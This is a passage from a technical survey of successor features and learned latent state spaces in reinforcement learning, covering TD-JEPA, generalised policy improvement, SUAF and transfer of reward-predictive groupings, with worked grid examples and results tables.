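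The agents with orthogonal features often had successor features that formed well-separated clusters, yet their policies were poor. Avoiding collapse is necessary, but it doesn't ensure that the features are useful for the task.

When the transitions change as well as the rewards, the features φ and the successor features ψ must both keep learning. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026), which builds on the method of Chua and colleagues, identifies this as a source of instability because each learns from the other while the environment is changing.

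### Separate encoders for states and tasks

A linear successor feature model uses φ both as the input to its predictions and as the features whose future totals it predicts. *TD-JEPA* (Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate encoder for each purpose. In the paper's example, a robot in a building needs joint positions and velocities to control its body, and the building's layout to describe a destination.

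The state encoder φ produces 256 numbers. The task encoder, which is written χ here because ψ already stands for successor features, produces 50. A third network T, the predictor, takes φ(s), an action and a task vector z. It learns the successor features of χ for a policy π_z, with a loss that has the familiar form

‖ T(φ(s), a, z) − χ(s′) − γ T(φ(s′), a′, z) ‖²

where a′ is the action that π_z takes in s′. The last two terms together form the target, which training treats as constant. A mirrored loss trains χ to predict φ. Each policy π_z learns to choose the action with the largest T · z, so the policies adapt to the features while the features adapt to the policies.

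The agent learns all of this without rewards, from a fixed set of transitions. When given a task, it fits the task's rewards with a weighted sum of the entries of χ(s), uses the weights as z and follows π_z without further learning. The 50 dimensions of χ therefore limit which rewards the agent can express, and the 256 dimensions of φ limit what it can represent about its situation. In Lehnert and Littman's model, a single number n sets both limits.

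Bagatella and colleagues tested the method on 65 tasks from two collections of simulated robot problems. ExoRL contains walking and navigation tasks, scored by return with a maximum of 1,000. OGBench contains navigation and object manipulation tasks, scored by the percentage of goals reached. The table gives average scores and includes a version of the method with one shared encoder. The strongest competing methods were FB, which learns a low-rank model of where the agent will be later, and BYOL-γ, which learns to predict the latent vectors of later states.

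| Tasks and input | TD-JEPA | Shared encoder | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExoRL, images | 629 | 598 | 582 (BYOL-γ) |
| ExoRL, body sensors | 661 | 658 | 648 (FB) |
| OGBench, images | 41.3% | 39.7% | 41.6% (BYOL-γ) |
| OGBench, body sensors | 38.0% | 35.2% | 39.0% (FB) |

TD-JEPA's clearest advantage is on ExoRL with images. Elsewhere it is about level with the best competitor, though no competitor does this well in all four rows. The averages hide large differences between tasks. With body sensors, TD-JEPA reached 20% of the goals in one maze where FB reached 52%, and no method exceeded 3% on a puzzle with images. Separate encoders help modestly, by 1% to 8% of the shared encoder's score. Bagatella and colleagues tuned every method's settings in each domain and reported results for the best ones, so the scores describe what each method can achieve with tuning.

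### What TD-JEPA proves about collapse

Bagatella and colleagues prove that the features in an idealised version of their method cannot collapse during training if they have not collapsed at the start. The idealised version has finitely many states, a linear predictor that is always optimal for the current features, and infinitely small gradient steps. Under these assumptions, ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training, where Φ is the matrix whose rows are the latent vectors, and the same holds for χ.

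If T is always the best linear predictor, features that start out linearly independent stay independent during training. Let E be the matrix of prediction errors, ΦT minus the targets. No weighted sum of the features can reduce these errors further, so ΦᵀE = 0. A gradient step changes Φ by a small multiple of −ETᵀ. To first order, the change in ΦᵀΦ is a multiple of ΦᵀETᵀ plus its transpose. Both are zero, so ΦᵀΦ does not change.

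The single-state example from the beginning of this section behaves the same way. Once F is 10, the error is 0, so training does not change φ. The danger arises when the predictor lags behind the features.

The guarantee also limits compression. Suppose the agent learns column world with n = 9 and starts with nine independent features. Since ΦᵀΦ cannot change, the features remain independent, so the nine cells can never merge into three columns, as they could with n = 3. A method that keeps every dimension in use can compress no further than the n dimensions the designer chose.

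In practice, networks learn in finite steps and predictors are not optimal, so Bagatella and colleagues add a penalty that pushes the average of φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ towards the identity matrix, and do the same for χ. All the methods they compared were sensitive to settings such as the strength of this penalty. The theorem helps explain why such training can work, but their results do not show that the method would avoid collapse without the penalty.

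### Checking a learned latent space

Touati and colleagues' eigenvalue count is a quick way to measure how many dimensions the features use, but the cut-off has to be relative to the largest eigenvalue. Their experiment used a fixed cut-off of 0.0001. If the one-hot vectors for column world are all shrunk to a length of 0.01, they are as informative as before, but their eigenvalues are about 0.00003 and would not be counted.

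Using few latent dimensions is a fault only if the task needs more. Column world needs only three, so a model with n = 9 that uses three is adequate. Nearly dependent features are a separate problem because they weaken the link between the successor-feature loss and the one-step model. By Lehnert and Littman's argument, the squared disagreement Δ² between the two models is at most the successor-feature loss divided by the square of the smallest singular value of the matrix of latent vectors. (Their paper prints the bound for Δ, but the proof is for Δ².) If that singular value is 0.01, even a loss of 0.001 allows Δ to be as large as 3.2.

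Distances between latent vectors reveal collapse directly if there is a baseline to compare them with. Cosine similarity can mislead because it can be high before any training. Long vectors with random entries between 0 and 1, like those at the start of Lehnert and Littman's column-world run, have an average cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting the mean vector first avoids this. It is more informative to compare pairs of states that should share a vector, such as two images of the same lock setting, with pairs that should not.

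The successor-feature error should be measured on data not used in training. Halving all the vectors halves the error, so one can divide it by the typical distance between the targets of different states. Where transitions are random, even a perfect model has some error, because a single next state differs from the average. One can estimate this unavoidable error from repeated transitions that start from the same state and action.

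None of these checks is enough alone. The table shows their results for four small representations, with γ = 0.9 and the matrices and reward weights fitted by least squares.

| Representation | Dimensions used | Largest successor-feature error | Largest reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column world, one vector per column | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Column world, one vector per row | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
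| Column world, one vector for all cells | 1 of 3 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Chain, s1 and s2 merged | 2 of 2 | 1.16 | 0 |

Grouping the states of column world by row passes every test except the reward error. The features vary, and they are perfectly predictable because the agent's next row depends only on its current row and its move, but they don't help predict reward. In the merged chain, the features predict reward but not future features, and this fault shows up only in the successor-feature error.

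How the agent stores φ determines what data can be held out for testing. If it uses a table, the test has to use new transitions between known states. A neural network can also be tested on states it has never seen, such as the new handwritten digits in the combination-lock experiments. Those experiments also compared predicted and actual rewards along whole trajectories, which tests the encoder, the transitions and the reward weights together. A single misread image at the start can make every later prediction wrong, so it helps to record the step where a sequence first goes wrong as well as the average error.

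## Reusing the latent space when rewards or transitions change

An agent that has learned a latent space has usually also learned successor features, reward weights and a policy, and some of what it has learned stays correct when the task changes. If only the rewards change, the successor features of the old policies stay correct, and the agent mainly needs new reward weights. If the transitions change too, the old successor features become wrong, but the representation φ may still be usable, because it only determines which states the agent treats as alike.

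### Choosing among stored policies

A single old policy may still be a poor one for the new reward. Barreto and colleagues deal with this through generalised policy improvement, in which the agent keeps the successor features of several policies π₁, …, π_n. For a new task with weights w, it evaluates them all with Q = ψ · w and takes the action with the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax_a max_i ψ^{π_i}(s, a) · w

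The agent makes this choice separately in each state, so it can follow one stored policy in one part of the environment and another elsewhere.

Suppose an agent can step left or right in a corridor of nine cells. It has stored two policies, one that walks to the left end and stays there, and one that does the same on the right. Two features mark whether the next cell is the left end or the right end. With γ = 0.9, the successor features at the third cell are (9, 0) for stepping left and continuing left, and (0, 5.9) for stepping right and continuing right. The 5.9 is smaller than the 9 because the right end is further away. If a new task gives a reward of 1 per step at either end, then w = (1, 1), and the agent goes left from the third cell and right from the seventh. This combined policy has a return of 9 from both cells, whereas each stored policy has a return of 9 from one and 5.9 from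 the other. If the right end gives a reward of 2 instead, the estimates for the third cell become 9 and 11.8, and the agent goes right after learning only the new w.

Barreto and colleagues prove that with exact values the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state. To see why, let Q_max(s, a) be the largest of the stored values Q^{π_i}(s, a). After the first action, a stored policy cannot do better than the best entry of Q_max in the next state, and the combined policy picks exactly that entry. Hence

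Q_max(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) Q_max(s′, π(s′))

Applying the inequality again to the Q_max on the right replaces another step of the estimate with rewards that the combined policy collects. As this is repeated, the right side converges to Q^π(s, a). If the stored values are accurate to within ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ).

The combined policy can also do much better than the guarantee. Suppose the agent in column world has stored "always left" and "always right", and a new task gives a reward of 1 whenever the next cell is in the centre column. Neither stored policy ever collects more than 1. The combined policy moves to the centre and then goes up or down forever, which is worth 10 from every column. It stays there because, at each step, staying in the centre for one more step is better than leaving at once.

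### How similar the new task has to be

A second theorem compares the combined policy with the best possible one. If the stored policies are optimal for tasks with weights w₁, …, w_n, then

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) ( φ_max min_j ‖w − w_j‖ + ε )

where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. If two tasks' rewards are never more than δ apart, the value of any policy differs between them by at most δ/(1 − γ). The optimal policy of the old task can therefore lose at most twice that amount on the new one. The difference δ is at most φ_max times the distance between the weight vectors.

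For one-hot features and γ = 0.9, the bound on the loss is 20 times the distance. A task with weights (0, 0.1, 1) is 0.1 from the original column world task, (0, 0, 1), so the loss is at most 2. The task that rewards the centre column is √2 from both stored tasks, so the bound is about 28. However, no policy can lose more than 10 on this task, and the combined policy loses nothing.

Barreto and colleagues suggest building a library of policies whose weight vectors cover the space of likely tasks. The agent can also use the distances between these vectors to decide which successor features to store when memory is short. But the library grows quickly with the number of features. To guarantee a loss of at most 2 for all weights between −1 and 1, a regular grid of stored tasks needs about 5,800 policies for three features and more than 10¹⁵ for ten. These are worst-case figures, and far fewer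 policies can be useful in practice.

Barreto and colleagues' main experiment used a continuous space with four rooms. The agent had to reach a goal while picking up objects of three classes, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, for 250 tasks in all. Four features are enough to describe these rewards exactly, and one agent was given such features. Others learned their features, not necessarily four, from data that a Q-learning agent had collected in the first 20 tasks. All the successor-feature agents earned more than twice the average return of an agent that reused old policies without successor features, and that agent earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. The agents with learned features seemed to improve faster than the one with exact features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this is because the learned features are active almost everywhere and so give the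 agent a denser signal to learn from.

In a second experiment, a simulated two-joint arm had to reach 12 targets, but the agent trained on only four of them. Its performance on the other eight improved along with its performance on the training targets. The researchers supplied one feature for the distance to each of the 12 targets, so the rewards of the held-out tasks were linear combinations of the features from the start. The experiment therefore shows that policies can transfer, but not that features can.

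### Features for unknown rewards

Since then, researchers have looked for features that an agent can learn from transitions alone, before it sees any reward. In Touati and colleagues' maze comparison, 100 dimensions were enough for some of these feature-learning methods but not for others.

Tang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *SUAF*, ask which part of an action's value needs learned features at all. They work with the advantage of an action, which is its value minus the average value of the policy's actions in the same state. For the fixed policy that collected the data, the advantage splits into an immediate and a delayed part:

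A(s, a) = r(s, a) − r̄(s) + (γ/(1 − γ)) Σᵢ σᵢ fᵢ(s, a) βᵢ

Here r̄(s) is the policy's average reward in s, and fᵢ is a feature of the current state and action. Each βᵢ is the average of the reward times another feature, gᵢ, over the situations the policy reaches later, and σᵢ measures how strongly the current action affects gᵢ in those situations. The agent learns fᵢ, gᵢ and σᵢ without rewards. For a new reward, it only has to compute the βᵢ and can then choose the action with the largest advantage. Choosing actions this way is one step of improvement over the policy that collected the data.

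Ordinary successor features require the reward to be a weighted sum of the features. Here, if the agent keeps every term with a nonzero σᵢ, the part of the reward that can't be expressed with the gᵢ has no delayed effect on the choice between actions. With |S| states, there are at most |S| − 1 such terms, however many actions there are. If the agent keeps only the first k terms, the average squared error is (γ/(1 − γ))² times the sum of σᵢ²βᵢ² over the dropped terms. The error can therefore be large when the reward depends mostly on those terms.

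The cycle of 100 states shows why the researchers keep the immediate part separate. For γ = 0.9, the eigenvalues in Ollivier's criterion were 5.26 for the best pair of waves and 1.31 for the slowest pair. The immediate part contributes 1 to each, and the delayed part contributes the remaining 4.26 and 0.31. A method that compresses the whole advantage with fewer than 100 features has a worst-case squared error of at least 1, because it uses some of its features to represent something the agent could have read off the reward. Computing the immediate part exactly removes this lower bound.

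The remaining, delayed part is still hard to compress. Tang and colleagues computed its best possible approximation with eight features in three small environments. The relative error was 0.81 in a grid with 50 states, 0.91 in four rooms with 104 states, and 0.98 in Taxi, where a taxi has to pick up and deliver a passenger.

Taxi also has an unusually difficult reward. Only 4 of the 2,400 reachable state–action pairs give a reward for a delivery. The first 64 terms contain 0.88% of this reward's delayed effect, measured by σᵢ²βᵢ², and 66% lies beyond term 256. Even with exact features, the agent's policy was hardly better than its starting policy with fewer than 280 terms, and it was optimal only with all 399. The agent did not solve the task with learned features, even at full size.

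The researchers then changed the reward to move the difficult part into the immediate term while keeping every advantage the same. Exact features then solved Taxi with few terms, and learned ones achieved 40% to 47% of the possible improvement. But constructing the change required the true transition matrix, and solving a system of equations with that matrix is most of the computation in evaluating the policy.

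The comparison with other methods kept the transitions fixed and varied the rewards. The table shows results on rewards unlike those the researchers used to develop the method. A score of 0 is the return of the data-collecting policy, and 1 is the optimal return. One-Step FB is a version of FB that models only the data-collecting policy.

| Environment and reward | SUAF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
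| Grid, two goals and a penalty area | 0.77 | 0.92 (BYOL-γ) |
| Grid, moving clockwise | 0.98 | 0.07 (One-Step FB) |
| Four rooms, two goals and a penalty area | 0.64 | 0.66 (FB) |
| Four rooms, moving clockwise | 0.63 | 0.11 (FB) |
| Taxi, pickup worth more than delivery | 0.64 | 0.05 (One-Step FB) |
| Taxi, fuel cost for each action | 0.25 | 0.25 (FB) |

On another Taxi reward, which penalised driving a passenger through the centre, no method improved noticeably on its starting policy. In both navigation environments, SUAF's lead comes entirely from the reward for clockwise motion. That reward depends on the action and is received immediately, so the exact immediate term captures it. For new combinations of goals, another method did as well or better. The learned features also had 49 dimensions for the grid's 50 states and 103 for the 104 states of the four rooms, so these results provide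 little evidence about compressed latent spaces.

In continuous tasks, SUAF used 50 dimensions for simulated walking robots and 128 for maze navigation and moving a cube. On held-out rewards it had the highest average in all four domains, but by small margins. On the Cheetah robot, SUAF scored 573 and One-Step FB scored 530, with standard deviations of 222 and 98 over eight runs. On the full set of tasks, SUAF came first only in the maze. On the Walker robot it scored 445, while ICVF, which learns features from passive data, scored 619.

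These rankings also depend on who runs the comparison. TD-JEPA scored 316 on Walker and 185 on Cheetah here, but the TD-JEPA paper reports an average of 661 over the ExoRL tasks with body sensors. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tuning and implementation matter as much as the choice of features.

### Keeping only the representation

When the transitions change, Lehnert and Littman propose keeping only φ. The agent learns the new task's transitions, rewards and values for latent vectors instead of states.

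The researchers tested this on two 10×10 grids, tasks A and B, with barriers and different goals. Moves fail 5% of the time. They first grouped task A's 100 cells into 50 classes by hand in two ways. One grouping joined neighbouring cells. The other joined cells with nearly equal optimal action values, which put cells from different corners into the same class because they were equally far from a goal. Both groupings contain enough information to solve task A. In task B, the corner cells (0, 0) and (0, 9) need different actions, but the value-based grouping puts them in one class. An agent with that grouping did not finish task B within 5,000 steps, while an agent with the neighbour grouping reached the goal quickly.

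They then replaced the hand-made groupings with learned representations of 50 dimensions. They learned the reward-predictive representation with a linear successor feature model and the value-predictive one with a variant of Q-learning, both from random walks in task A. In task B, they kept both representations frozen, and the agent used a fixed set of transitions to fit each action value as a weighted sum φ(s) · q_a. For each data set size, they drew 20 sets and counted how often the resulting policy reached the goal within 22 steps, which they regarded as close to optimal.

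The agent with the reward-predictive representation often found such a policy from small data sets. It needed less data than a tabular agent that estimated task B's transitions and rewards cell by cell and then computed the best policy. The agent with the value-predictive representation almost always failed. Every run either succeeded within 22 steps or reached the limit of 5,000.

The comparison favours reuse in one respect, because the tabular agent did not have the data from task A. Reuse is therefore worthwhile only if the agent already knows task A or will meet several tasks like task B. However, the value-predictive agent also had the data from task A, and it did not help.

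The result also goes beyond the exact theory. In a grid with barriers and a few goals, hardly any two cells are bisimilar, so a model with 50 dimensions for 100 cells makes errors. The clustering showed that mainly connected cells had similar learned vectors. Treating two neighbours alike does little harm in task B as long as no new barrier or goal separates them.

### When another dial matters

Lehnert and Littman's second transfer experiment uses a combination lock, which makes the limits of reuse easier to see. The lock works like the one with handwritten digits, including the broken right dial. It has three dials with five digits each, which gives 125 states, and each action turns one dial by one step. The winning combination depends only on the left and middle dials, which must both show 4, so 25 classes are enough.

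The researchers learned a real-valued representation of this lock and clustered its vectors into classes. They also built a value-predictive grouping, which merges states that have identical optimal action values. Q-learning agents then used these groupings on two new locks, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs.

In both new locks the left dial turns the other way and the winning combination is different. In Test Lock 1 the right dial is still the broken one. There, the agent with the reward-predictive classes learned almost as fast as an agent with a hand-made grouping that ignores the right dial, and much faster than an agent with no grouping. Even with the left dial reversed, the next setting of the left and middle dials still depends only on their current setting and the action.

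The value-predictive grouping prevented the agent from finding an optimal policy. In the training lock, the reward is four turns away when the left dial is at 1 and the middle dial is at 3, and also when both dials are at 2. Turning either dial is a good choice in both states, so all their action values agree and the grouping merges them. In Test Lock 1, the winning setting is 2 on the left and 3 in the middle. The agent now has to turn only the left dial in the first state and only the middle dial in the second, but it cannot tell the two states apart.

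In Test Lock 2 the middle dial is broken and the right one works. The winning combination is 2 on the left and 3 on the right. The reward-predictive classes did worse than no grouping because they keep the middle digit, which is now noise, and discard the right digit, which the agent needs. The frozen network from the lock with handwritten digits did better after a similar change, but its competitors also had to learn from images, while the ungrouped agent here received the digits directly.

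### What the new task must preserve

The old classes remain valid in only one of the two locks. For them to remain valid, states that share an old class must also meet the two conditions for bisimilar states in the new task, with equal expected rewards and equal probabilities of moving into each old class. The rewards and transitions of a class may change by any amount, as long as they change in the same way for all its members. In column world, the grouping by column remains valid if left and right swap places, if moves start to fail half the time, or if the reward moves to the centre column. It is no longer valid if a wall blocks only the top row.

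An agent that uses the latent space can still do well on a task that violates these conditions. Suppose only the top right cell of column world gives a reward. The column classes can no longer predict the reward for moving up in the right column, which is 0 from the bottom cell and 1 from the other two. But an agent that moves right until it reaches the right column and then always moves up follows a shortest path to the goal and stays there. If only the middle right cell gives a reward, the agent needs to know its row. Always moving right then has a value of 10 from that cell and 0 from the cells above and below it, an average of 3.3, while an agent that sees its row can get 10 from all three.

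When feature vectors are real-valued, the conditions on merged states are not enough. A linear model can be reused only if the new expected next vectors and rewards are again linear in φ. On the cycle of 100 states, φ gives every state its own vector, so no merged pair can violate the conditions. If each move now covers two states instead of one, the matrix for a move becomes a rotation by 7.2 degrees, and the two features are still enough for prediction. But if a wall instead blocks the step from state 99 to state 0, no 2×2 matrix fits, because the other 99 states require a rotation while state 99 requires the vector to stay where it is.

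### Searching for groupings that transfer

Lehnert and colleagues ask which kind of grouping an agent should look for if it expects more tasks. They compare reward-predictive groupings with reward-maximising ones, which only have to let the agent collect the most reward in the current task. In their version of column world, the agent is rewarded only for stepping from the centre column to the right column, and moving right is the best action everywhere. A reward-maximising grouping can therefore put all nine cells into one class. Moving right then appears to give an average reward of 1/3 and the other moves appear to give none, so the agent still chooses correctly.

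This grouping is smaller than the three column classes, but it has little use in other tasks. Suppose a new task rewards every step that ends in the centre column. The agent then has to go right from the left column, left from the right column, and up or down in the centre column. With a single class, it must behave the same way in every cell. Always moving up gives a return of 10 from the centre column and 0 from the other two, an average of 3.3, whereas an agent with the column classes gets 10 from every cell.

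In some of their simulations, they enumerate every possible grouping and pick the best by each standard, so the comparison of standards doesn't depend on how well a learning algorithm searches. This is possible only in very small tasks, because even nine cells can be grouped into three classes in 3,025 ways. In other simulations, the agent learns its groupings from data with linear successor feature models.

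The simulations become progressively harder. In the first setting, one grouping fits all tasks. In the second, different tasks need different groupings, as the two test locks did, and the agent must work out which stored grouping applies. In the third, it also learns the new task's transitions and rewards while making this choice. The researchers report that reward-predictive groupings keep their advantage throughout, while reward-maximising ones compress a single task well but fail to generalise when rewards and transitions change.

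In the last setting, an agent learns to play a musical scale on a guitar and then has to play other scales. The rewarded notes, the transitions and the best policy all change, but the structure of the fretboard does not. Lehnert and colleagues compare their agent, which can keep its grouping of states, with one that transfers successor features and has to relearn them. They call this "zero-shot" transfer, which is accurate for the grouping, but the agent still has to learn how the classes behave in the new task.

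### Describing the transitions with weights

Discarding all predictions when the transitions change may be wasteful if they change in only a few ways. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, treat transitions the way successor features treat rewards. They assume that every transition probability is a weighted sum of known features:

p(s′ | s, a) = η(s, a, s′) · p

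The weight vector p describes the current task's transitions, as w describes its rewards. In a grid where the agent sometimes slips sideways, two features are enough to represent the transitions. One gives the probability of each next cell if the move works, and the other gives it if the agent slips. With p = (0.8, 0.2), the agent slips on one move in five.

In place of the vector ψ(s, a), the agent learns a matrix τ(s, a) with one row for each transition feature and one column for each reward feature. Its value estimate is then

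Q(s, a) = pᵀ τ(s, a) w

Each matrix is specific to a policy and to the transition weights q under which the agent learned it. If the new weights p equal q, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, the formula uses the new transitions for the first step and the old ones for all later steps.

Suppose a move in the three-state chain now succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The old successor features still value s1 at 8.1. The formula lowers this to 0.9 × (0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 8.1), or about 7.7, but the true value is 6.7 because later moves can fail too.

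Nikulski and colleagues extend the task-distance bound to this setting. Let κ be their bound on the total change in next-state probabilities. If the rewards are the same, γ is 0.9 and the stored values are otherwise exact, the loss is at most 2,000κ times φ_max‖w‖. No policy can lose more than 20 times φ_max‖w‖, so the bound on the loss is informative only if κ is below 0.01. In the slippery grid, the chance of slipping would have to change by less than half a percentage point.

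Most of the 2,000κ comes from the stored task whose transitions differ most from the new ones, since any stored policy can determine the next action. Adding a policy to the library never hurts if transitions are fixed and values are exact. But when transitions change, a policy from a very different environment can lead the agent to choose worse actions, so it may be better to leave it out.

Their experiment used a 3×4 grid with one blocked cell and two terminal cells worth 1 and −1. The tasks varied in the step reward and in how often moves worked. The agent trained on four combinations, in which moves worked 65% or 95% of the time and the step reward was −0.02 or −0.2. The researchers then tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the correct weights p and w each time. The table shows how often its action matched the optimal one and the average error of its action values. The baseline learns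 successor features for many policies but does not represent the transitions.

| Agent | Optimal actions | Value error |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 93.6% | 0.063 |
| Baseline, same four training tasks | 86.7% | 0.131 |
| Trained with varying rewards only | 86.8% | 0.186 |
| Trained with varying transitions only | 91.3% | 0.263 |

The agent that trained only on varying transitions had the worst value estimates but chose optimal actions second most often, because an error that is similar for all actions does not change which action has the highest estimated value. In this grid, knowing how often moves fail apparently mattered more for choosing actions than knowing the exact penalty for a step.

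Nearly all the test tasks lay between the training tasks, so the experiment mostly shows interpolation. In another test, the agent had to estimate p and w itself from a few interactions with the new environment. Over its first 50 steps, it collected far more reward than an agent that started from scratch. The baseline adapted to only some of the environments.

Nikulski and colleagues supplied both sets of features by hand and left learning them from data as an open problem. One-hot features over all combinations of state, action and next state would always satisfy their assumption, but even this 11-cell grid would need 484 features.
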